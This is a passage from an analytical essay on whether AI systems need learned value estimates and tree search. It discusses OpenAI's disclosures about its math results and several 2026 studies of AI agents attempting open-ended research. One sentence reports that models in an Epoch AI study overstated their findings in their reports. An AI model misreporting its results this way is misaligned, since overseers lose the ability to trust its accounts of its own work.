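Laboratories disclose little that would help test claim 3, that a system must learn explicit value estimates. In its account of the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI gives the number of agents, messages and tokens, but mentions neither a critic in the model's training nor a tree search during the run. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result in 2025, Marcus asked how the model's design differed from earlier ones, what data it had trained on and what each problem had cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the company disclosed none of this. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI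 researcher, did say that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train two other models, including one that came second in a programming contest.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have said whether it trained the models behind the 2026 proofs with a critic. If the models trained without one, claim 3 would be false for some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but if they had one, the proofs would be compatible with Silver and Sutton's expectation that value functions will return.

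The evidence on tree search is a little better. Thousands of agents that exchange written messages do not search a tree the way AlphaGo does, so unless OpenAI left an important part of the system out of its account, its agents solved a Millennium problem without that kind of search.

### Research without an exact check

All of these results come from areas that Sutton exempted from his argument, where the rules are known and a computer can test the answer. Language models have done much worse at research where neither is true.

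In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results provide little evidence about models' ability to invent one.

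This task did have a score, because a training method either improves a model or doesn't. But unlike scoring a game of Go, each measurement takes time and money, and a small gain can be noise. Good estimates of an idea's promise should help most when a model can run only a limited number of experiments.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions that people had investigated but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Still, the agents did not fail at writing code or running experiments, which models do well.

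Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction but focuses on the verifiable tasks. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI. Epoch AI's results suggest that improving AI is harder than he implies, at least for the models Epoch tested. Williams leaves open the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

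The weak results are not evidence for AlphaGo's method, since no system of AlphaZero's kind has a better record on open-ended research. A value network learns from final scores, and such research rarely produces one that anyone trusts. To learn value estimates for research, a system would need many completed projects with a reliable verdict on each, and some verdicts take years to reach.
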